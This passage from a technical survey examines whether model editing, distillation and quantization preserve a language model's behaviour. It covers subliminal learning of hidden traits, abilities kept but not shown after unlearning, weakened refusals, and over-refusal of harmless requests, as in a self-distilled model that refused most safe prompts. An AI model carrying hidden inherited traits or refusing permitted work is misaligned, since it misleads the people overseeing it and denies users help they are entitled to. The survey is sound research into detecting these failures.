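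Suresh and Hariharan found a similar limit for AlphaEdit with batches of 100. In Llama 3 8B, the new fact was more likely than the old one in 99 percent of cases after 2,000 edits, but in only 49 percent after 5,000, which is about chance. GPT-J also fell to 48 percent after 5,000 edits, but returned to 98 percent after 10,000. More edits seem unlikely to repair a damaged model, and they leave open whether the GPT-J result is an evaluation error.

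The edited models also wrote incoherent text in this study, even when their scores for individual facts matched the published ones. Suresh and Hariharan corrected a likely fault in the text-generation code, which seemed to fix the unedited models' text but not the edited models'. They couldn't determine whether the remaining incoherence came from the code or from the edits.

The method failed on some newer designs. After 2,000 edits to Gemma 2 2B, only 45 percent worked, possibly because this model rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. Even if an edit stores the right value in the matrix, the rescaling can change what reaches the residual stream.

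BetaEdit's success over many edits also depends on each edit having a different subject. When Liu and colleagues used the key from the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", many edits had nearly the same key and interfered with each other. In Llama 3 8B, success fell to 54.7 percent after 300 edits and to zero by 2,000. Several edits to the same subject would interfere in a similar way. According to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), newer methods for long sequences of edits include LOKI and EvoEdit, which updates the null space as edits accumulate.

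### Training an editor on unrelated prompts

MEND's training objective penalizes changes to unrelated behavior. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) train small networks to turn an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a better weight change. The gradient for a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix has 100 million entries, far too many to process directly. But the gradient from a single token is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. MEND's networks take the 20,000 numbers in these vectors and return two new vectors, whose product gives the edit.

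During training, MEND makes a practice edit and then minimizes

−c · log p_edited(y′ | x′) + KL(p_original(· | x_loc) ‖ p_edited(· | x_loc)),

where x′ is a rephrased version of the edited question, y′ is the desired answer, x_loc is a randomly chosen unrelated prompt, and c sets the balance between the two terms. If the unrelated prompt produced the key (0.6, 0.8) in the worked example, the second term would penalize the edit for any effect on the model's predictions there. ROME's objective counts the change in that key's value, whether or not later layers use it.

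For single edits to GPT-2 XL, MEND trained on similar questions gave the new answer 99.4 percent of the time, almost the same as ROME's 99.8. MEND did far worse with several edits. After 107 ordinary CounterFact edits to Llama 2 7B, perplexity was about 44,600 with MEND and 37.5 with ROME, compared with 37.25 before editing. MEND is trained on edits to the original model, and Yang and colleagues suggest that its predictions may get worse as successive edits change that model. Its KL term protects behavior only under the conditions included in training.

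### When related facts don't change

An edit can also be too contained. After a ROME edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, a model may still leave it out when asked about landmarks in Paris. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse fact needs its own edit, and the same is true of MEMIT. This is because ROME attaches the new value to the Space Needle's key, while a question that starts from Paris produces a different key, which ideally still returns its old value. In the worked example, the key (0, 1) returns the same value before and after the edit, which is desirable if the key belongs to an unrelated fact but a failure if it belongs to a consequence of the edited one. Squared error on old keys does not distinguish between these cases.

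Li and colleagues found a related gap with longer texts. They edited Llama 3 8B to give a new long answer to a question, then scored its responses by word overlap with reference answers. With MEMIT, the score was 90.4 out of 100 on the original question, 80.8 on a paraphrase and 47.4 on sub-questions. BLUE raised the sub-question score to 52.2. Differences in wording can lower these scores even when an answer is right, but the gap suggests that the model learned to reproduce the text better than it learned to use the information in it.

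Restricting ordinary training to a few layers involves a similar compromise. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B meanings for invented words by training small added matrices. When they trained these in every layer, the model used the new meanings correctly in new contexts 84.9 percent of the time, but avoided them in only 39.7 percent of cases where they didn't apply. When they trained them only in early layers, the model avoided the meanings in 68.0 percent of those cases, but used them correctly in new contexts only about 41 percent of the time. Even with training confined to early layers, the model still applied the new meanings in 32 percent of the cases where they didn't apply.

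### Refusals after editing

Suresh and Hariharan also tested edited models on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe. Llama 3 8B's score held steady for about 5,000 AlphaEdit edits, then dropped sharply. GPT-J's score changed little, and those of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B were stable after an initial drop. The stability of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J provides little evidence about safety, because their developers never trained them to refuse harmful requests.

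The drop in Llama 3 8B is hard to interpret as well. The score combines unsafe and harmless requests, so the model could have started answering the unsafe ones, refusing the harmless ones, or writing nonsense. The model was also losing general ability. Over the 10,000 edits, its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its refusals probably got worse as part of this general decline, and the results don't show that editing damages refusals in particular.

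Ramnauth and Scassellati cite earlier evidence that repeated or large-scale editing can weaken safety behavior. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) cites earlier findings of hidden harms in edited models and reports testing a chat version of Llama 2 7B, edited with ROME, for harmful answers. The tests cover only that method and model, so they can't show how far the problem extends.

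Even a few ROME edits may disrupt rare requests, because the factor C⁻¹ in its formula pushes the change toward directions that seldom appear in Wikipedia, the text used to estimate C. Suppose the edited key is (1, 0.1), and old keys have an average squared size of 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. The output for a common key, (1, 0), then moves by half the shift required at the edited key, while the output for a rare key, (0, 1), moves by five times that shift. If C were the identity matrix, the common key's output would move by almost the full shift and the rare key's by only a tenth of it, so the weighting roughly halves the damage to the common key but makes the damage to the rare key about fifty times as large.

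AlphaEdit goes further by restricting the change to directions that its sample of protected keys hardly uses. Harmful requests might depend on those directions, but that needs testing. If they do, adding keys from harmful requests to the protected set might help. Counting refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately would show whether it did.

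## Does a student that matches its teacher inherit its behavior?

Quantization, pruning and editing all start from the original model's weights. A distilled student may be smaller than its teacher and start from random weights, in which case it gets from the teacher only what it learns by imitation. Developers including Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team use distillation to train their models. How much of the teacher's behavior a student picks up depends on both its starting weights and how closely it matches the teacher.

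### Imitating outputs and hidden layers

The standard method, which Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2015, compares the two models' output probabilities. As Guigon and colleagues write it for language models, the student minimizes

(1 − α) · L_data + α · τ² · KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student).

L_data is the cross-entropy loss on real text, and α balances the two terms. The temperature τ divides every logit before the softmax. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, a temperature of 2 changes these to about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The student then learns more about how likely the teacher rates the alternatives, information that a single correct answer doesn't contain. The factor τ² compensates for the smaller gradients at high temperatures.

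FitNets first trains the lower half of the student on a hidden-layer loss,

‖h_teacher − R(h_student)‖²,

and then distills on outputs as usual. R is the learned map between layers of different widths. In Guigon and colleagues' smallest student, R has to turn 640 numbers into 2,560. R learns along with the student, and the finished student doesn't include it. A low loss therefore shows that one can predict the teacher's activations from the student's. The student's later layers may still use that information differently, or ignore it.

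In 2021, Stanton and colleagues found that even students with the capacity to copy their teachers perfectly often made noticeably different predictions.

Guigon and colleagues compared the two kinds of imitation in students that started from random weights, giving each method the same amount of computation. The teacher had 3.4 billion parameters and a loss of 2.397 on web text. The table gives the students' losses with the best settings for each method.

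| What the student learned from | 123 million parameters | 735 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 3.063 | 2.639 |
| Teacher's outputs | 3.005 | 2.609 |
| Outputs and a hidden layer together | 3.005 | 2.608 |
| A hidden layer first, then outputs | 3.000 | 2.607 |

Starting with the hidden layer lowered the loss slightly at every shared setting, with most of the improvement where ordinary distillation did badly. No method was consistently best on six other tests. Guigon and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers found larger gains partly because they tuned output distillation less carefully or didn't count the extra computation.

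Matching hidden layers seems to help more when the student starts with some of the teacher's layers. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) built students of 9, 18 and 24 layers by copying layers from a fine-tuned 36-layer Qwen3 8B. Matching both hidden layers and outputs improved their scores on a commonsense test by 2 to 3 percent over matching outputs alone. These students have the same width as the teacher and already represent information in a similar way, so their layers were matched directly, without a learned map. *Token Distillation* (2025) found no significant difference between hidden-layer and output objectives on a much smaller task, learning vectors for new vocabulary items.

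Matching hidden layers alone can fail completely to preserve a model's behavior. In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026), students of Qwen3 1.7B that learned only from its hidden states had a perplexity of 83,248, compared with about 18 for students that learned from its outputs. Guessing uniformly over Qwen3's vocabulary would give a perplexity of roughly 150,000, so the first group was hardly better than guessing, although its training loss had visibly fallen. These students may have failed because a loss on hidden states doesn't train anything after the matched layer, including the matrix that produces the logits.

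### Puzzle: local training, then joint training

NVIDIA has used both stages on large models. In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) looked for versions of the attention and MLP layers in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct that need less computation. The candidates included attention layers with fewer heads, narrower MLPs, single linear layers and no layer. They trained each candidate separately on a billion tokens to reproduce the original layer's output from the original layer's input, using squared error relative to the size of that output.

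To choose among the candidates, they put each one into the original model by itself and measured the KL divergence of the final predictions. A solver then picked the combination with the lowest total divergence within their speed and memory limits. The resulting model has 51 billion parameters and generates text up to 2.17 times as fast as the original.

Every candidate had learned from clean inputs, so none had learned to handle the others' errors. Bercovich and colleagues therefore added a second stage, training the assembled model on another 45 billion tokens to match the original's output probabilities and the direction of its activations at every layer. The table includes a smaller model they derived from Llama 3.1 8B in the same way. MT-Bench rates written conversations out of 10.

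| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 81.66 | 8.93 |
| 51B version, local training only | 78.39 | 8.67 |
| 51B version, after joint training | 80.20 | 8.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.40 | 8.34 |
| Faster version, local training only | 65.25 | 7.29 |
| Faster version, after joint training | 65.46 | 8.25 |

Local training alone kept 96 percent of the larger model's MMLU score, which is impressive for layers that had never been trained together. In the smaller model, joint training restored nearly all of the lost conversation score but only 0.2 of the 4.2 points lost on MMLU. Perhaps mismatches between layers do more harm in long replies and are easy to repair, while knowledge that the more efficient layers never stored is harder to add.

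Matching outputs doesn't explain all of the improvement. In shorter runs of 5 billion tokens on the 51B model, matching only the outputs gave scores of 79.33 and 8.68, and matching only the hidden layers gave 79.40 and 8.74. The second model did slightly better even though its predictions were further from the original's, with a KL divergence of 0.16 compared with 0.10. Training the layers together may matter more than which of the two signals they learn from. But joint training doesn't make up for a poor choice of layers. After joint training on 10 billion tokens, a model assembled at random from the same trained candidates kept 87 percent of the original's average score, compared with 99 percent for the model chosen by the solver.

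### How a trait passes through unrelated data

These tests check whether the student acquired what its developers wanted. It may also acquire something they didn't want and never tested for. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of random-looking numbers. The researchers keep only the replies that consist entirely of numbers in the requested format. They then train a student, a copy of the same base model that never receives the instruction, to predict those replies. The student often answers "owl" when asked for its favorite animal.

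Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that Cloud and colleagues sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano by shuffling the numbers across all the replies. The student still saw the same numbers, so their order and their pairing with the prompts must have carried most of the signal. In another control, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from independent random weights.

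Their theorem explains why a shared start could matter. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical weights, and one small training step on some trait changes the teacher's weights by Δ. On an unrelated input, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small gradient step of size ε to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by εJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

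Δᵀ(εJᵀJΔ) = ε‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. The teacher's step went straight down the gradient of its own trait loss, so a student step that overlaps with it lowers that loss too, or at worst leaves it unchanged to first order. The input can be anything. (With KL divergence instead of squared error, the Fisher matrix from the earlier sensitivity formula appears between Jᵀ and J, and the conclusion is the same.)

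A model with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Both weights start at zero, the trait score is a, and the output on number lists is a + 2b. Training the teacher to have the trait raises a to 1, which also raises its output on number lists to 1. A student trained only to match that output moves along the gradient (1, 2) until it reaches a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. It then matches the teacher on number lists and has a fifth of its trait score. In a student with different weights, raising a might lower the trait score instead, and the same training would then bring the score to −0.2.

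The theorem covers only one small training step, but training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) follows the effect through a whole training run in a small image network. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits. The student started from the same random weights and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs, which are unrelated to digits, on images of pure noise. It then classified 55 percent of real digits correctly, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

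At each step, Kitkana and Arora then removed the part of the student's gradient that would also have improved digit recognition. Accuracy fell to 10 percent, yet the student matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before. Two students with nearly the same distillation loss can therefore differ greatly in an ability that the loss doesn't measure. The removed part was tiny, as the average cosine similarity between the distillation gradient and the digit-recognition gradient was only 0.0075. A small bias that persists over many steps is therefore enough to teach the student to recognize digits.

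How much of the teacher's behavior the student inherits also depends on how much of the teacher's change shows up in the matched outputs. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, mainly study quantum circuits but include ordinary networks for comparison. They started with a network that could classify both digits and clothing, and trained a teacher from it to confuse trousers with sandals. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. In a very narrow network, the student confused the two items about 41 percent as often as its teacher did. Students hardly ever confused them in two convolutional networks, and wider versions of the first network also passed on less of the confusion. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) similarly concludes that the two models' gradients align less when the student matches only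 a few outputs.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the experiments with instructed teachers, because an instruction leaves the teacher's weights unchanged. Feng and colleagues cite another explanation, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which is that the student learns a direction in its activations that has roughly the same effect as the instruction.

### Does the student need the same starting weights?

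Later work has weakened the claim that a shared starting point is necessary. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer an animal and had them generate numbers, then trained students on those numbers. Each student started from the same model as its teacher or from a related one. Control students were trained on numbers generated without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and those students' median gain in percentage points. "Different training data" means a different order for the Pythia models and different text for the OLMo models.

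| Student's relation to the teacher | Pythia 160M: above all controls | Median gain | OLMo 1B: above all controls | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initial weights, different training data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initial weights, same training data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

The effect appears in every row, but it is far weaker when the two models differ. In Pythia, the frequencies of the numbers alone accounted for between 40 and 92 percent of the transfer. This may help explain how a preference passes between different models, because a model could respond to a skewed set of numbers without having the teacher's weights.

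When the students learned from the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary text, those that were the same kind of model as the teacher had no consistent advantage. This is easier to explain, because a teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability everywhere, and the student can copy this directly. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, almost none of the preference passed from Pythia 160M to the larger Pythia 410M, but some still passed between copies of the same model.

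The training method also strongly affects how much behavior a student inherits. In Feng and colleagues' tests, a student that could adjust all its weights named the cat as its favorite animal 3 percent of the time. A student restricted to a rank-1 adapter, a small added matrix that can change each weight matrix in only one direction, did so 87 percent of the time. Penalizing large weight changes also strengthened the effect. Such restrictions may favor a simple, general change like "love cats" over memorizing thousands of number patterns, though an engineer might expect them to keep a student closer to its original behavior. These figures are close to a worst case, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer for each setting.

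Feng and colleagues also correct an earlier result. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer peaked at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks, and full fine-tuning could produce it given far more data. Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia 160M.

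Nief and colleagues also found that a test can miss an inherited trait if its system prompt differs from the one used in training. They trained a Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a system prompt telling the model that it was ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9 percent with Qwen's default prompt, which was below the 8.9 percent baseline. Testing only for the teacher's trait can also mislead, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often gained more of a similar trait than of the one their teacher had.

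### What a fresh student leaves behind

A student can also match its teacher's outputs and still have different hidden abilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on the English alone. They then taught two students, one starting as the bilingual model and the other from random weights, to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages.

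Both students matched the oracle almost perfectly, and neither predicted Korean any better than it did. But when Lee and colleagues trained all three models on Korean, the student that had started as the bilingual model learned it quickly. The other student learned about as slowly as the oracle, which had never seen Korean. The results were similar for multiplication and division. So the first student had kept an ability it no longer showed, one that the second student had never acquired.

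This suggests a way to make unlearning last, since it otherwise tends to be fragile and can be undone by quantization, for example. Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with three standard unlearning methods, then distilled each result into a fresh student. The students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers did. But the student's quality also depended on the teacher's. In the arithmetic test, the method that suppressed multiplication and division least thoroughly and damaged addition and subtraction most also produced the weakest student.

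Training a fresh student takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues tried a compromise called UNDO. It copies the suppressed model, shrinks the copy's weights, adds random noise to them, and then distills the suppressed model into the damaged copy. More damage gives more resistance to relearning but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant as one trained from scratch on filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It did less well at removing hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 2B. Relearning became slower, but the MMLU score fell by nearly 5 percent, and other methods had a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues think the cause was too little distillation.

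Lee and colleagues' results fit well with subliminal learning. A student that starts with its teacher's original weights can develop a whole trait from a faint trace in the teacher's outputs because it already has the necessary structure. For the same reason, it can keep an ability that the teacher's outputs no longer show. A student that starts with random weights mostly learns what the outputs reveal on the text used for distillation. In each case, the student can match its teacher well on that text whether or not it has the trait or ability. Training a student with random weights shouldn't remove a harmful tendency that the teacher openly displays, though, because the student would learn it from the outputs.

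### Refusals in distilled models

Even a perfect copy of the teacher's refusals may be undesirable. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) measured how often two Gemma 3 models refused harmless requests before any distillation. With one prompt template (the wording around the request), the student refused 10 percent and the teacher 32 percent, so imitation would have made the student refuse more of them. With another template, the student refused 19.5 percent and the teacher 12 percent, so imitation would have made it refuse fewer.

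Distillation aimed at safety can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), Qwen2.5 14B Instruct originally answered 84 percent of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous. After five rounds of learning from its own outputs, it answered 31 percent. Of its refusals, 169 were indirect and one was direct, so a test that searches for phrases like "I cannot" could have missed most of the change.

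*SafeSteer* (2026) uses a teacher that researchers have pushed so far toward refusing that it turns down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Students in all four model families learned from this teacher without inheriting this behavior, probably because the method limits where the student imitates the teacher.

Safe training examples don't guarantee a safe student either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to harmful prompts in several languages, and the students became less safe. The researchers sorted 28,190 of these responses to find those that were technically safe but discussed the dangerous subject closely. A student could learn from them to engage with harmful requests without learning where the teacher stops.

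A distilled model may refuse less than it used to because its fine-tuning data contained no refusals, whichever model wrote the answers. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) uses a design that can separate this effect from the teacher's influence. It weakens a teacher's refusals by steering its activations along the refusal direction, and collects the teacher's answers to harmless prompts with and without the steering. It then trains one student on each set of answers and tests both on harmful requests.

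Suppose the starting model answers 5 percent of harmful requests, the normal teacher's student answers 15 percent, and the weakened teacher's student answers 25 percent. Neither student saw a refusal in training, so the normal teacher's student rose 10 points because of fine-tuning on harmless answers, and the other student rose 10 points more because of the change in its teacher. If steering had raised the teacher's rate from 5 to 55 percent, a fifth of that change would have passed to the student through harmless answers. Without the normal teacher's student for comparison, an engineer would have attributed all 20 points to the change in the teacher.

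## Which whole-network checks catch which failures?

No single check catches every failure described so far, so anyone who changes a model has to decide which failures to look for. The table matches six checks to some of them.

| Check | A failure it would catch | What it can miss | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer error on new text | Cross-block fitting that overfits its calibration text | Equal errors that do unequal damage | Running one block at a time |
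| Error after the last layer | A small model that amplifies errors from its early layers | Whether the error affects any prediction | Running the complete changed model |
| KL divergence of the predictions | An SAE that lowers the loss but moves predictions away from the original's | Large changes on rare prompts | The same run, plus the original's predictions |
| Answer flips | A 4-bit model with almost the same benchmark average but different top predictions | Behavior outside the benchmark | Running a benchmark on both models |
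| Direct behavior test | A 4-bit model whose refusal rate falls by 68 points | Kinds of request that nobody included | Generating and judging hundreds of answers |
| Restoring original parts one at a time | A layer where a small error does a lot of damage | Faults spread over several layers | One behavior test per part |

None of these checks would detect the ability to use Korean that a distilled student had kept but no longer showed. Lee and colleagues found it only by training the student on Korean again.

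### Following an error to the output

Measuring a layer's error on new text mainly reveals overfitting. Measuring the error after the last layer also captures the effect of later layers, but a large final error can mean either that the changed part was a poor match or that later layers amplified a small mismatch.

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* separates these causes for SAEs by splicing a reconstruction into Llama 3 8B at one layer and measuring the divergence from the original after each later layer. Errors from SAEs at layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two layers, and the final predictions diverged by more than 11 bits (about 7.6 nats, the unit used in the earlier examples). Errors from layers 12 to 20 started smaller but still grew a lot, while those from layers 24 to 30 started small and hardly grew. So even a fairly good reconstruction at a middle layer can change the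 predictions a lot, and inserting the SAE later may help more than training a slightly better one. The choice of layer made much less difference in GPT-2 small.

### When an average hides a failure

Suppose the KL divergence between a changed model and its original is 2.0 on 1 percent of prompts and 0.005 on the rest. The mean is

0.01 × 2.0 + 0.99 × 0.005 ≈ 0.025.

A model with a divergence of 0.025 on every prompt has the same mean. The first model is closer to the original on 99 prompts out of 100, but its predictions on the last one may be very different. If those rare prompts are the harmful requests, the mean would hide the change. Reporting the divergence separately for each type of prompt, such as harmful requests, code and ordinary questions, would reveal it. Reporting the largest values would too. The 99th percentile alone might not, because in this example it falls on the boundary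 between the rare prompts and the rest.

The same averaging makes it hard to compare KL figures from different reports. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, looked for a measure that predicts how often a model's most likely next token changes. The best was total variation,

TV = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|,

averaged over positions in the text. Across 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 models, the share of changed top tokens was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95 percent of cases.

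KL has no such fixed relationship, because for small errors it grows with the square of the change in the logits, so large changes get extra weight in the average. In Felicio's data, total variation averaged a little under half the square root of each token's KL. If the figures in the example above were for tokens instead of prompts, the model with a divergence of 0.025 on every token would change about 8 percent of its top tokens, and the model with rare large divergences would change about 4 percent.

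This matters little when choosing between versions of one model on one text, where KL gave the lower score to the version that changed more predictions in only 0.2 percent of pairs. Across different models and texts, KL did so in 11 percent of pairs and total variation in 1 percent. The near-constant ratio also held on computer code for eight models, though it fell to 0.91 for one of three models that Felicio tested later. Because total variation is still an average, it would favor the model with the rare large failures in the example, so it needs the same breakdown by prompt type.

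Storing the original network's predictions for 128 segments of 2,048 tokens, with a vocabulary of 128,000, would take about 67 gigabytes at 16 bits per probability. Felicio kept only the 64 most likely tokens at each position and combined the rest, which typically changed the KL by 0.3 percent. Doing the same here would reduce the storage to about 0.1 gigabytes.

### Answers that change while accuracy holds

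A benchmark score is an average too. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and Yi chat models with their quantized versions. Across six quantization methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about 2 percent of the original's, but up to 13.6 percent of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They called these changes flips and didn't count changes from one wrong answer to another.

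About as many answers improve as get worse, even though three of a question's four options are wrong. This happens because wrong answers change more often than right ones. A model's margin, the gap in probability between its first and second choices, tends to be smaller when it is wrong, and small errors reverse close decisions most easily. On the MMLU knowledge test, Llama 2 70B had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. With one 4-bit method, 13.2 percent of this model's wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0 percent of its right ones.

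Suppose a model with those rates starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. It loses 30 of them and changes about 53 of its 400 wrong answers. If 40 percent of those changes are to the right option, slightly more than chance, it gains 21 right answers. Accuracy falls by only 0.9 points, although 51 answers have flipped between right and wrong.

Dutta and colleagues found that KL divergence and flips rose together almost perfectly on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Neither measure shows whether the changes are for the better, however. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, therefore counted gains and losses separately. On a test with N questions,

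new score = old score + (gains − losses) / N.

They applied this to 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6 35B and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter coding model. Across all versions, those with higher KL tended to have lower benchmark scores (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86, respectively). Among the versions closest to the original, which people would most likely choose from, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24. In that group, KL still predicted how many answers had changed (0.94 and 0.55), but not whether the changes raised or lowered the score.

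This collapse is partly due to how Nikolić and colleagues defined the group. They set the KL cutoff so that no significant correlation with quality remained below it, and with only 16 or 17 models per group, a moderate correlation could go unnoticed. But the narrow range of KL doesn't fully explain the collapse, because KL still predicted the number of changed answers well. The 99th percentile of KL ranked these versions no better than the mean did, so extreme values are a poor way to choose the best of several good versions, though an engineer can use them to find prompts worth reading.

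In a more extreme example from Felicio, two pruned versions of Gemma 3 4B had the same KL divergence on school math problems, 0.10, and changed nearly the same share of tokens. But magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8. Felicio measured the divergence on fixed text, which leaves out how the changes add up over a complete solution.

### The statistics of a refusal test

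With harmful requests, it is usually clear which changes are for the worse. Suppose an engineer gives the same 500 harmful requests to the original and the changed model. The changed model answers 30 that the original refused and refuses 5 that the original answered. The refusal rate falls by only 5 percentage points, although 7 percent of the outcomes changed. If the 35 changes had split 18 to 17, the refusal rate would have hardly moved, and only a comparison of individual prompts would have revealed the change in behavior.

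If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 5 would occur about once in 45,000 tests, so this one is very unlikely to be chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the net loss runs from 2.7 to 7.3 points. Using the same prompts for both models makes this interval much narrower. If the original had refused 450 of 500 requests and the changed model 425 of a different 500, the estimated loss would still be 5 points, but the interval would run from 0.9 to 9.1.

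A model that passes every trial in a test may still give harmful answers in use. If it gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so the test can only rule out rates above about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. At a rate of 1 percent, the model would give about 1,000 harmful answers to 100,000 such requests. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials.

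The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 prompts are 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the wording doesn't affect the result, the test has only 30 independent trials and the limit rises to 9.5 percent. An automated judge that misses some harmful answers raises the limit further. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test, whereas people looking for a jailbreak will keep trying until they find a prompt that works.

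The test also needs harmless requests, scored separately, since there a new refusal counts as a loss.

### Measuring danger recognition before the answer

Generating and judging so many answers takes time. *Silent Alarm* proposes a test called JADR (Jacobian Assessment of Danger Recognition) that needs no answers, because it examines the model after it has read a prompt but before it writes the first token.

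At each layer, JADR takes the activation at the last position of the prompt. It multiplies this by a matrix that estimates how changes at that layer usually affect the final layer, then uses the model's output matrix to turn the result into a ranking of tokens. The top 100 tokens indicate what the model might be about to mention. JADR counts how many of them are on a fixed list of words about refusal, risk and illegality, and sums the counts across all layers.

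The researchers did this for 313 harmful requests and 320 harmless ones that sound alarming. Their main score, SafetyAUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request has a higher count than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The alarming wording of the harmless requests makes it harder for a model to score well by reacting only to words like "kill".

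The paper tested six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight. Four of the full-precision models scored above 0.97. A version of Qwen3 4B with its refusal direction removed scored only 0.59 and gave harmful answers to 90 percent of the harmful requests. Rounding to 8 bits changed every score by at most 0.011. At 4 bits, the score of the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, fell from 0.895 to 0.854, while Qwen3 4B and 8B lost less than 0.01. A similar score for words associated with complying rose by 0.04 to 0.05 in all three models. The paper concludes that growing compliance is the main weakness of quantized models.

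The models' answers don't support that conclusion. At 4 bits, the share of harmful answers didn't rise in any of the six models, and in Qwen3 1.7B it fell from 20.4 to 18.8 percent. The study therefore can't show whether JADR would have detected an increase in harmful answers.

A model can also recognize danger without refusing. A version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training scored 0.976, but an automated grader marked 34.5 percent of its answers as harmful, and a search for standard refusal phrases found no refusals. This model tends to point out that a request is illegal and then offer an alternative, which the grader may have mistaken for help with the request. The researchers write that passing the screen "is not a safety certification" and that tests of the model's behavior should follow.

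### Restoring original parts to locate a fault

After a test fails, an engineer can look for the source by restoring the original weights in one layer at a time and rerunning the failed prompts. With 32 layers and 30 failed prompts, this means generating 960 more answers. If restoring one layer brings the refusals back, keeping that layer at full precision may be enough to fix the model.

The results can mislead when several layers contribute. Suppose the refuse-minus-comply score from the earlier example starts at 0.5, and rounding errors in two layers each lower it by 0.3. The score is then −0.1 and the model complies. Restoring either layer raises it to 0.2, so each looks like the sole cause. If each error lowers the score by 0.6 instead, the total is −0.7. Restoring one layer raises it only to −0.1, the model still complies, and neither layer appears to matter. Recording the score itself,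 or the probability of a refusal, would show the partial improvement in both cases. (In a real network the effects needn't add up like this.)

*Silent Alarm* reports that restoring full-precision weights in a few layers of a 4-bit model noticeably changed its behavior. The researchers chose those layers using the refusal direction rather than how well each layer separates harmful from harmless prompts. A layer that separates these prompts well doesn't necessarily determine how the model responds to them.

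### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* also turns the spliced-model test into a statistical guarantee. With a chosen level of confidence, the original model's average loss on new text is at most

L_spliced + gap + Δη + sampling margin.

L_spliced is the loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place, using only features that appeared in a separate calibration text. The gap is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the spliced model with all its features. η is the share of new texts that need a feature missing from the calibration text, and Δ is the most the loss on one text can vary. The sampling margin shrinks as the test gets larger.

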